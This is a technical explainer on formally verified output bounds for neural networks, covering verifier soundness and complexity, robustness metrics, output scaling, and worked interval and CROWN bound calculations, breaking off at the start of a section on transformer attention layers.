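# Measuring neural network safety with formally verified output bounds across training

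## What a verified output bound is

A verified output bound is a number B with a proof that a particular neural network's output is at most B for every input in a stated set, called the input region. The proof covers even inputs that nobody has tried. A program that searches for such proofs is called a verifier. Engineers want these bounds where a high output does damage, for instance by making an aircraft turn the wrong way. Because B is a single number, they can recompute it during training and see whether it falls.

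### The network and the property

Most of the work concerns feedforward networks with ReLU units. In a feedforward network, numbers pass one way, from the input through a series of layers to the output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The final layer usually skips the ReLU so that the output can be negative. A unit is active when its sum, including the bias, is positive and inactive when it is negative. For a fixed set of active units, the network only adds constants and multiplies by them. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and its pieces meet where units switch between active and inactive.

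Training sets the network's weights and biases. It usually starts from random values and adjusts them over thousands or millions of steps. Each step runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and biases saved at one point during training. Each checkpoint is a complete network with its own largest output, so a bound proved for one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

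The basic property, in the form that Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024), in *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, use, is

max f(x) ≤ B, over all x in X

where f is the network and X the input region. Their network sorts points into two classes, with negative outputs for one class and positive outputs for the other, so its decision threshold is 0. If the property holds with B = 0 over a region that contains the whole negative class, the network never puts a member of that class on the wrong side. (Whether staying under a threshold amounts to safety in any wider sense is a separate matter, and depends on how well somebody chose the property.)

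A network small enough to check by hand shows what such a proof looks like:

f(x1, x2) = relu(x1 + x2) + relu(x1 − x2) − 2.5

Let x1 and x2 each range from −1 to 1, and let the decision threshold be 0, so that any output above 0 is a failure. There are two ReLU units, hence four cases:

- Both units are active. Then f = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) − 2.5 = 2·x1 − 2.5, and since x1 is at most 1, f is at most −0.5.
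- Only relu(x1 + x2) is active. Then f = x1 + x2 − 2.5, which is at most 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5.
- Only relu(x1 − x2) is active. Then f = x1 − x2 − 2.5, again at most −0.5.
- Neither is active, and f = −2.5.

The network reaches −0.5 everywhere along the edge x1 = 1, for example at x2 = 0, so its true maximum is −0.5. This is 0.5 below the threshold, so the four lines of algebra prove that the network is safe, as the property defines it, for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs.

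### Why testing many inputs is not enough

Running a network on many inputs and looking for a bad output takes less computation than verifying a bound, but it can be badly misleading. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) showed this on a task with no ambiguity. The network has to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on, where one sphere has radius 1 and the other has radius 1.3. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

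Then they searched for errors deliberately, starting from a correctly classified point and moving it along its sphere for up to 1,000 steps in whatever direction raised the loss. This turned up misclassified points nearby. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Random sampling keeps missing the errors because they occupy almost no volume, even though they are near typical points on the sphere.

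If a network passes 20 million tests without an error, the rule of three puts its error rate below about 1.5 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. There could still be no bad inputs or infinitely many, and more clean tests would lower the limit on the error rate without ruling out bad inputs.

The same paper also describes a simpler network, with squares in place of ReLUs, where checking 500 coefficients shows whether any errors exist. After training on a million examples, this network too passed 20 million random tests, yet more than 300 of the coefficients were wrong, and each wrong coefficient guarantees misclassified points. The paper gives the network's error rate as 10^-20 in one place and 10^-11 in another. Even at the higher rate, finding one mistake would take a hundred billion random points on average.

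### Attack value, true maximum, verified bound

A deliberate search beats random testing, but it can still miss errors. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors when they ran the search in fewer than 100 dimensions, and they noted that this did not prove that none existed. Much confusion comes from mixing up the best output a search has found, the best output that exists, and the proven limit on how good an output can be.

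The attack value is the largest output that a search for bad inputs has turned up. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that makes the output worse and moves back into the input region whenever a step leaves it. The true maximum is the largest output the network produces anywhere in the region, whether or not anybody knows it. The verified output bound is the number B from the proof. They always stand in this order:

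attack value ≤ true maximum ≤ verified output bound

On the small network, a search that starts at x1 = 0.2, x2 = 0.1 increases x1 to the edge of the square, because f rises with x1, and returns the true maximum, −0.5. A search that starts at x1 = −0.5, x2 = 0.1 stays there and returns −2.5, because both units are inactive and f is flat in every direction. A quarter of the square is flat like this. An attack value of −2.5 would accurately report what the search found, but it would underestimate the network's maximum by 2.

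The verified bound errs in the other direction. Any number from −0.5 upwards is a valid bound for this network, so a verified bound of 3 does not mean that the network ever outputs 3. A verifier that proves f ≤ −0.4 proves that the network is safe. If it can only prove a positive bound, the question of safety stays open, even though the network is just as safe.

The gap is the verified output bound minus the true maximum, and it measures how loose the bound is. Since the true maximum can be computed only for small networks, Soletskyi and Dalrymple subtract the attack value instead, which can overstate the gap but never understate it. On networks small enough to compute the true maximum, they found that the attack value nearly equaled it, which is some reassurance, but only about small networks.

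Verifiers therefore return one of three verdicts. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls its own verifier's verdicts "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". With a threshold of 0, a bound at or below 0 verifies the property, an attack value above 0 falsifies it, and anything else is unknown.

### How the field began

Work on verified output bounds grew out of two worries. The first was that image classifiers could be easily fooled. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that accurate classifiers would mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice, and inputs altered in this way became known as adversarial examples. The second was about the safety of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose developers wanted to replace a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks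 that fit into 3 megabytes. Earlier certification had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, judged insufficient to prove that a network had no faulty behaviour. Existing verifiers could handle perhaps 20 hidden units, and each ACAS Xu network has 300, so they wrote a new one. The first property they checked was a simple output bound. When the other aircraft is more than about 56,000 feet away and far slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score, so a high score here risks a needless alert. Reluplex proved this bound for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. When checking a different property, it found an input where a network contradicted the table it was meant to replace.

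### Sound, complete and slow

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, but completeness takes time. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) describes state-of-the-art verifiers as incomplete in general. They can fail to prove a property that holds, but any proof they do produce is still valid.

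A soundness proof applies to the method on paper, and the program that implements it may still be unsound. Katz and colleagues proved their method sound and complete, but they ran it in floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that rounding errors meant the program lacked that guarantee. Bugs are another risk. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) counted results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winning tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, had one such result, and fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94.

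Verifiers are not always required to be complete because the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, and every known method for solving them has a worst-case running time that grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. Here the question is whether the region contains an input that breaks the property, and the certificate is the bad input itself. Proving that no bad input exists is just as hard in the worst case, and no short certificate is known for it in general.

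Katz and colleagues showed the hardness by building logic out of ReLUs. Their starting point was 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete puzzle: given a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", can one choose true or false for every variable so that all the clauses hold? Write true as 1 and false as 0. "Not q" becomes 1 − q. A clause with terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − relu(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

which equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Add up n clauses and the sum reaches n exactly when every clause holds. Proving that this network's output stays below n is therefore the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution, and a fast verifier would be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

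The original proof did not show that a bad input can always be written down in a reasonable number of digits, and it mishandled inputs between 0 and 1. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired both gaps and found that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network to within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. They also showed that essentially no method is faster than enumerating the network's linear pieces, which takes time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs and with the number of layers. This result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time.

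Checking every combination of active and inactive units, as in the four cases above, takes up to 2^n cases for n units, or about 10^90 for an ACAS Xu network. Soletskyi and Dalrymple timed alpha-beta-CROWN, which splits a problem into cases, on a series of networks they had trained to be safe. It took 0.4 seconds with 5 inputs, 106 seconds with 8, and 7,484 seconds with 10. They report no time for 15 or more inputs.

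NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. Reluplex often had to split on only about a tenth of the units, and the rest were resolved without splitting. Its 41 proofs of the "clear of conflict" bound took 394,517 seconds in all, an average of more than two and a half hours each. By 2026, Ladner and colleagues report, three tools could settle all 186 standard ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Faster hardware accounts for some of that improvement, and better methods for much of the rest. The same tools still fail on some harder problems. On image classifiers trained specifically to be provable, alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

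### Estimates that resemble proofs

Because these proofs take so much computation, people also use statistical estimates, some of which resemble verified bounds. The CLEVER score, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates how far an input must move before a classifier changes its answer. The method samples random points around the input, measures how steeply the output changes at each, and uses extreme-value statistics to estimate the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. If the samples miss a narrow steep patch, the score comes out too high with no sign of the error in the calculation, so the score doesn't prove that any distance is safe.

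SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, takes a similar approach. It samples the input region, improves on the most extreme outputs it finds, and declares the property safe if none of them violates the property. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". It declared 115 properties safe on ACAS Xu and received no penalties there, but it received two on 21 queries about image-generating networks. Such a tool is useful for deciding where to use a verifier, but it computes an attack value.

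Randomized smoothing is more rigorous and easier to confuse with verification. The version that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 adds random noise to an input many times, has the network classify each noisy copy, and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and the winning class has at least 99% of the vote, a theorem guarantees that the winning class stays the same for any input within a distance of about 1.16 of the original. The theorem is sound, but the 99% is estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, typically 99.9%. The certificate also applies only to the majority vote, which is a different function from the network, so it does not bound the network's own output on any single input.

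## Choosing the property and the number to record

A verifier can compute four kinds of number for a checkpoint: an output bound, a critical radius, a certified accuracy, or a violation rate. These measure different things and can rank the same two networks in opposite orders, so anyone comparing checkpoints has to pick one and measure it the same way each time.

### The four numbers

For the output bound B from the previous section, we fix the input region X and record the smallest B for which the verifier proves f(x) ≤ B throughout X. This measure suits a network where one output matters and the input region can be specified. It can also show progress before the verifier can prove safety. For example, if safety requires f(x) ≤ 0 and B falls from 3 to 1, the bound is closer to the threshold even though the verdict may be "unknown" both times.

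A critical radius keeps the decision threshold fixed and lets the region grow. For an input x0 that the network classifies correctly, it is

r(x0) = the largest ε for which the verifier proves the answer correct at every x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for a distance, usually L2 (ordinary straight-line distance) or L∞ (the largest change to any single input value). For the small network in the previous section, the largest output within L∞ distance ε of the origin is 2ε − 2.5, so the critical radius there is 1.25, if inputs may leave the original square. The radius is in the units of the input, such as pixel brightness or sensor error, so an engineer can compare it directly with the disturbances they expect. But every input has its own radius, and a single average can hide how the radii are spread. The usual average, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*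 (2023) defines it, counts a misclassified input as a radius of 0.

Certified accuracy fixes the radius as well as the threshold, and counts inputs:

certified accuracy at ε = (test inputs classified correctly with r(x) ≥ ε) / (all test inputs)

Recording whether each input verifies at a fixed ε takes only one proof attempt per input, and it makes sense when the application determines the tolerance. But at ε = 0.03, raising an input's verified radius from 0.001 to 0.029 does not change the result.

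Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, proposed a pair of statistics that recovers some of the lost detail. Let ρ(x) be the true distance from x to the nearest input that gets a different answer. Then

frequency = Pr[ρ(x) ≤ ε]

severity = E[ρ(x) | ρ(x) ≤ ε]

Frequency is the share of inputs with a failure within ε. Severity is the average distance to the failure among those inputs, so a smaller severity is worse. Suppose two networks each fail within 20 grey levels on 10% of images. If the average distance is 18 levels for one and 2 for the other, the second is much more fragile. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important in most cases, because a network with a low frequency is robust most of the time.

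Their measurements were estimates, though. They searched only the linear piece of the network around each input, so they could miss a nearer failure in another piece and report too low a frequency. They also showed that the result depends on the search method. After they retrained a network on failures found by an older method, the network looked more robust when tested with that method, but not when tested with their own.

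The violation rate is the share of the region where the network breaks the property. With a threshold of 0, it is

violation rate = volume of {x in X : f(x) > 0} / volume of X

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) argues for recording the share of inputs that violate the property, because a yes-or-no verdict cannot rank two unsafe networks. For example, raising the small network's constant from −2.5 to −1.9 gives it a maximum of 0.1 on the square, and raising it to −1.5 gives a maximum of 0.5. A verifier finds both versions unsafe, but the first violates the property on 2.6% of the square and the second on 14.1%.

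To compute the rate exactly, Marzari and colleagues use a verifier to check whether a region contains any violation and whether it contains any safe input. If it contains both, they cut it in half and repeat, then add up the pieces where every input violates the property. On a toy network with two inputs, they counted 8,951 violations among 10,201 grid points, or 87.7%. The problem is #P-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for counting solutions, so for larger networks they offer a randomised method that bounds the rate with a stated confidence.

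The violation rate equals the probability of failure in use only if inputs are uniformly distributed over the region, which they rarely are. In high dimensions, the rate can also be tiny even when the network is fragile, as Gilmer and colleagues found with 500-dimensional spheres.

### Around a data point or across a region

Most work on image classifiers uses local properties, which cover a small region around one data point, because nobody can formally specify the set of all pictures of a horse. A local property only requires that slightly altered copies of a labelled horse photograph get the same label. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, which requires the network to assign every x within ε of the original image the same class it assigns to the original. A classifier outputs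 one score per class, and *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) reduces the property to a requirement that the true class's score minus each other class's score stay positive throughout the region. Negating these differences turns the requirement into an output bound with a threshold of 0.

Local proofs leave out the inputs between the chosen points. This omission is serious for a controller but often avoidable, since many controllers take only a few physical quantities with known ranges. For example, the ACAS Xu property about distant, slow aircraft covers a whole range of encounters. Soletskyi and Dalrymple argue that the safe region of a control system is too large to treat as a small perturbation around its centre. In their own experiment, on the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, the region is a full ball that contains the whole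 inner class, so a single proof covers that class. However, bounds over large regions are much harder to make tight.

No classifier that gives more than one answer can be robust everywhere, because its answer has to change somewhere, and inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) avoids this problem by exempting inputs that the network classifies with low confidence. For a network trained on German credit data, the lowest confidence threshold at which robustness held for all remaining inputs was 0.75. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) records the same kind of threshold for classifiers of tabular data, but in some settings no input produces the confidence that the search returns, so a guarantee at that threshold may not cover any inputs.

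Reinforcement-learning policies, networks trained by trial and error to choose actions, use both kinds of region. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. Its network scores three actions (forward, left and right), and the property is that forward never gets the top score for any sensor noise within a stated limit. This check covers a single decision. According to the survey, a policy can be locally robust at every step and still end up somewhere unsafe, because small errors compound over a long run. Proofs about whole runs need a model of the environment and far more computation.

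People who train policies also want to know where and how often the policies fail, so that they can retrain on the bad regions or override the policy there. The violation rate is most useful for this purpose. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a counterexample alone doesn't show whether a policy breaks the rule nearly always or only in extremely rare cases. Marzari (2026), in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, uses verification to choose among trained policies and to guide their training, for tasks such as robot navigation and steering a colonoscope. A later section reports violation rates measured on trained policies.

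### The output has no natural scale

Take the small network again and multiply its last layer, including the bias, by 10:

f(x1, x2) = 10·relu(x1 + x2) + 10·relu(x1 − x2) − 25

Multiplying every output by ten keeps its sign, so every decision stays the same. But a true maximum of −0.5 becomes −5, a proved bound of −0.4 becomes −4, and a loose bound of 3 becomes 30. The gap between the bound and the true maximum also grows tenfold. A plot of the raw bound would therefore show a large change even though the network's decisions had not changed.

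Rescaling can also reverse a ranking. The version with constant −1.9 has a maximum of 0.1, and the version with −1.5 has a maximum of 0.5. Multiplying the first version's output by 10 raises its maximum to 1, so it now looks worse than the second, although it still breaks the property on only 2.6% of the square.

Ordinary training does something similar. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which for a single output and a correct answer is log(1 + e^−m), where m is the distance of the output from 0. An input in the safe class with output −0.5 has a loss of 0.47. Multiplying the output by 10 gives −5 and reduces the loss to 0.007, so training favors a change that affects no decision. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its scores by any number above 1 lowers the loss.

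Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, saw this happen in small networks learning modular arithmetic. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the updates mostly scaled up the scores. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, trained networks on a similar task with and without weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The margin between the right score and the rest levelled off with weight decay, near 18 at a common setting, but kept rising without it. *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (2019) reports that the spread of the scores also grew with training time in image classifiers.

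A raw bound is a poor way to compare networks trained with cross-entropy to those trained with squared error. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), the cross-entropy networks had scores about 15 times larger.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to record only which side of the decision threshold the bound falls on. Multiplying the outputs by a positive number doesn't change the side, provided the threshold is 0 or scales with the outputs. The ACAS Xu limit of 1,500 is in raw units, so dividing every score by 10 would make the property far easier to satisfy without changing any advice. That limit is meaningful only because the developers trained those networks to reproduce a table of scores in the same units. Recording only the side also shows whether a network passes, but not whether a failing network is getting closer to passing.

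Score differences remove one source of drift, since adding a constant to every score leaves them alone, but they still grow when the scores are multiplied. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, remove both effects by dividing one difference by another:

(z_true − z_best other) / (z_1st − z_3rd)

Here z_1st and z_3rd are the highest and third-highest scores, so the ratio needs at least three classes and can't be used on a network with one output. They designed it, with the sign reversed, as an objective for attacks, after finding that the scale of the scores can interfere with an attack as well as a bound. One image classifier had such large scores that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounded to zero almost everywhere, so PGD failed. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack far more effective.

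Confidence has the same defect as raw scores because it depends on their scale. If two classes differ by 1 in score, the standard conversion to percentages gives the leader 73%, and multiplying the scores by 10 raises that to 99.995%. Afzal and colleagues define a relaxed form of robustness that ignores wrong answers below a chosen confidence, such as 80%, but rescaling alone could push a wrong answer above that threshold.

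Another approach is to divide by the size of the weights. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, define the normalised margin as

(smallest margin on any training example) / ‖θ‖^L

where ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights and L is the number of layers. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^L, and the division cancels this exactly. One could divide an output bound in the same way.

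The cancellation fails when the network has biases. Doubling every weight and bias in the original small network gives 4·relu(x1 + x2) + 4·relu(x1 − x2) − 5, whose maximum is 3, so the network becomes unsafe. Even without biases, the method works only when all layers grow together. If the bias is removed and just the last layer is multiplied by 10, the maximum divided by ‖θ‖² drops from 0.33 to 0.10, though only the scale of the outputs has changed. Dividing the bound by the spread of the outputs on a fixed set of test inputs cancels any common factor, but that ratio can also improve because ordinary outputs have spread out while the worst one has not changed.

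The critical radius avoids the problem because it measures distance in the input. For the small network, it is 1.25 at the origin before and after the multiplication. Finding it requires repeated proof attempts. It also depends on the choice of distance and how the inputs are scaled, but those stay the same from one checkpoint to the next.

### Why accuracy belongs beside the number

A network that outputs −1 for every input is useless, because it classifies every dangerous input as safe, yet it satisfies f ≤ 0 over any region. Its violation rate is 0, and its critical radius is unlimited for every member of the safe class. The frequency of Bastani and colleagues is also 0, because it compares the network's classifications with each other and ignores the correct label.

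Soletskyi and Dalrymple therefore list accuracy next to the guarantee. Their networks have a proved recall of 1.0 on the inner sphere, meaning they classify every point of it correctly, and an overall accuracy between 0.914 and 0.969. Because the two classes are equally common, a network that always chose the inner class would also have a recall of 1.0, but an accuracy of only 0.5. Their largest network has an accuracy of 0.918, which implies that it misclassifies about 16% of outer points. They could not add a matching guarantee for the outer class, because their method can only bound the output over the filled-in ball, which includes the inner sphere. Requiring outputs of at least 0 on one class and at most 0 on the other would force the network to output 0 everywhere.

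The average critical radius can also be higher for a classifier that always gives the same answer. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares such a classifier, on a balanced two-class problem, with one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. The constant classifier has the higher average radius with 200 noisy copies per input (0.913 against 0.909), but the lower one with 100.

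Combining accuracy and radius into one score does not fully solve this. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) uses the geometric mean of accuracy and average radius, both in percent, with the radius measured against a preset maximum. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a normally trained network with 91.84% accuracy scores 0.14 because the paper's fast, loose bounds prove almost nothing about it. A network that labeled every picture a horse would score 10, since it would be right on 10% of the pictures, each with the maximum radius.

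## Computing a bound with intervals and linear relaxations

A verifier has to bound the network's output over a whole region to record any of the four numbers in the previous section. The sound methods that need the least computation do not search through cases. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range for each unit in turn, and CROWN bounds the output by a linear function of the input. Both usually return a number above the true maximum, and neither can prove that the small example network is safe.

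### Interval bound propagation

IBP starts with the range of each input and works forwards, one layer at a time. If a value lies between l and u, its range has centre μ = (u + l)/2 and half-width r = (u − l)/2. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the rule for a linear layer with weight matrix W and biases b:

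new centre = Wμ + b

new half-width = |W|r

Here μ and r are vectors of the centres and half-widths of the previous layer's intervals, and |W| contains the absolute value of each entry of W. The half-widths add regardless of the weights' signs, because in the worst case every input is at whichever end of its range moves the sum furthest from its centre. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the range after a ReLU runs from relu(l) to relu(u).

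In the example network, relu(x1 + x2) + relu(x1 − x2) − 2.5, each input has centre 0 and half-width 1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both have centre 0 and half-width 2. They range from −2 to 2, and after the ReLU each hidden unit lies between 0 and 2, with centre 1 and half-width 1. The output then has centre 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5 and half-width 2:

−2.5 ≤ f ≤ 1.5

The lower limit is exact, but the upper limit is 2 above the true maximum of −0.5.

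All of that error enters in the final addition. An output of 1.5 would require both hidden units to equal 2 at the same input, but the first equals 2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = 1, and the second only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1. IBP stores a separate range for each unit and ignores that x2 affects them in opposite directions, so it allows their sum to reach 4, although the sum never exceeds 2.

### CROWN: linear bounds carried back to the input

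CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keeps track of shared inputs. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines over the range [l, u] of the unit's input z. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always active and both lines are z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and both lines are 0. Neither case loses anything. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, meaning that its input can take either sign within the region, and the lines are

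upper line: relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

lower line: relu(z) ≥ αz, for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range.

The calculation works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden units. For an upper bound, CROWN replaces each unit with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative, since multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. It then writes each z in terms of the layer before, collects terms, and repeats until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function a·x + c, which reaches its maximum over a box when each input with a positive coefficient is at its upper end and each input with a negative coefficient is at its lower end.

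In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both units, so the upper line is 2(z + 2)/4 = z/2 + 1. Substituting gives

f ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 − 2.5 = x1 − 0.5

The terms in x2 cancel, and since x1 is at most 1, f ≤ 0.5. This bound has half the error of IBP, but it is still positive, so the verdict remains "unknown".

The remaining error comes from the upper lines. The line z/2 + 1 is above relu(z) by 1 − |z|/2, which is 0 at either end of the range and 1 in the middle. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both units have z = 1 and each line is 0.5 too high. At x1 = 1, x2 = 1, one line is exact and the other is 1 too high. The two errors add up to 1 everywhere on the edge x1 = 1, which equals the difference between 0.5 and −0.5. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on verifying feedback systems that contain neural networks, gives the general rule that linear bounds are exact at layers that only multiply by constants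 and add, so they lose precision only at nonlinear operations.

No better upper line in z exists, because any valid line has to pass on or above both ends of the ReLU's graph. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, get around this limit by bounding the ReLU in terms of the unit's own inputs instead of their sum. Since x1 ≤ 1 and 1 + x2 ≥ 0,

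relu(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2

and similarly relu(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these gives f ≤ −0.5, the true maximum, and proves the network safe. The choice of inequality matters, though. Both units also satisfy relu(z) ≤ 1 + x1, and using that twice gives 1.5, no better than IBP. A unit with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues find the tightest one at any given point in time proportional to the number of inputs. In their tests, a fast backward method built on these inequalities verified more cases than the best possible method restricted to lines in z.

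For a classifier, the choice of quantity to bound also matters. Singh and colleagues work through a two-input network whose inputs can each move by 0.3. IBP puts the correct class's score between 0.6 and 2.3 and the other score between −1.3 and 1.6. These ranges overlap, so they do not prove that the classification stays correct. The ranges that CROWN's method gives for the two scores do not prove it either. But applying the same method directly to the difference between the scores gives a lower bound of 0.2, which does prove it. If the inputs could each move by only 0.15, IBP would be enough to prove this.

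### What alpha-CROWN optimises

The slope α of each lower line can be chosen freely. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. On large networks for handwritten digits and small photographs, they used this rule to prove radii 19% to 26% larger than those from an earlier method that gave both lines the same slope.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the method now called alpha-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes α by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. Every α between 0 and 1 is valid, so the bound still holds if the optimisation stops early, though it is looser. Changing α in an early layer also changes the ranges l and u in later layers, and therefore the upper lines there. This can make alpha-CROWN tighter than linear programming, which finds the best bound for the relaxed network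 but holds those ranges fixed. With the same fixed ranges, alpha-CROWN can at best match linear programming.

On the example network, alpha-CROWN leaves the upper bound at 0.5. Both output weights are +1, so the calculation uses only the upper lines and α never appears in it. These lines depend on l = −2 and u = 2, which are exact, and there is no earlier ReLU layer whose slopes could change them.

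Optimising α improves the lower bound. Because u = |l|, the rule of Zhang and colleagues sets both slopes to 1, which gives f ≥ 2·x1 − 2.5 ≥ −4.5, worse than the −2.5 from IBP. Gradient descent would move both slopes to 0 and recover −2.5, the exact minimum. Linear bounds are therefore not always tighter than intervals, so a verifier can compute both and keep the better one.

### Unstable units, region size and depth

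In a ReLU network, all of CROWN's error comes from unstable units. On a smaller square, with x1 between 0.3 and 0.7 and x2 between −0.2 and 0.2, both hidden units in the example network receive inputs between 0.1 and 0.9, so both are always active. CROWN gives f ≤ 2·x1 − 2.5 ≤ −1.1, which is exact. IBP gives a looser bound of −0.7 because it adds the two units' maxima of 0.9, even though no single input produces both.

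Enlarging the region loosens both bounds. Within L∞ distance ε of the origin, they are:

| Method | Upper bound on f | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 2ε − 2.5 | 1.25 |
| CROWN | 3ε − 2.5 | 0.83 |
| IBP | 4ε − 2.5 | 0.625 |

An engineer using IBP would therefore record half of this network's true critical radius. Switching verifiers between two checkpoints could look like a large change in the network.

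In this example the error grows in proportion to ε, but in deeper networks it can grow much faster. At z = 0, the upper line of an unstable unit is too high by −ul/(u − l), which increases as the range widens. A wider region also makes more units unstable. The errors from unstable units widen the ranges in the next layer, which loosens the lines there and can make more units unstable. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) points out that the number of unstable units also limits exact verifiers that split them into cases.

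IBP can lose precision with depth even without a ReLU. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example with a state of two numbers. Each step rotates the state by 45 degrees, shrinks its length to 85% and adds an input of size at most ε. The true state never gets longer than about 4.7ε. But a rotated box needs a larger upright box around it, so the half-width that IBP computes after t steps is

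2.5ε(1.2^t − 1)

This is about 93ε after 20 steps and 23,000ε after 50. Every step is linear, so carrying the bound backwards, as CROWN does, would lose no precision.

### Cost

IBP takes about as long as running the network twice. A single backward pass of CROWN is also fast. Li and colleagues compare it to the gradient calculation in one training step. However, CROWN needs the range of every hidden unit before it can draw the lines, and the tightest ranges come from treating each hidden unit as an output and running a backward pass for it. In a network with m layers of n units, one pass takes time proportional to mn². There are mn units, so the total is proportional to m²n³. Doubling the width multiplies the time by eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by four.

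In 2018, Zhang and colleagues bounded a network with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. alpha-CROWN repeats the calculation many times, but Xu and colleagues, running it on a graphics processor, still found it 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that takes less computation, using intervals for the hidden units and linear bounds only for the output.

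### Attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are harder to bound because they contain operations that a plain ReLU network lacks. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or image. In an attention layer, each token computes a score for every token by multiplying pairs of values, called queries and keys, and adding the products. The softmax function then turns the scores s1, …, sK into positive weights that add up to 1:

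weight of token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s1) + … + exp(sK))

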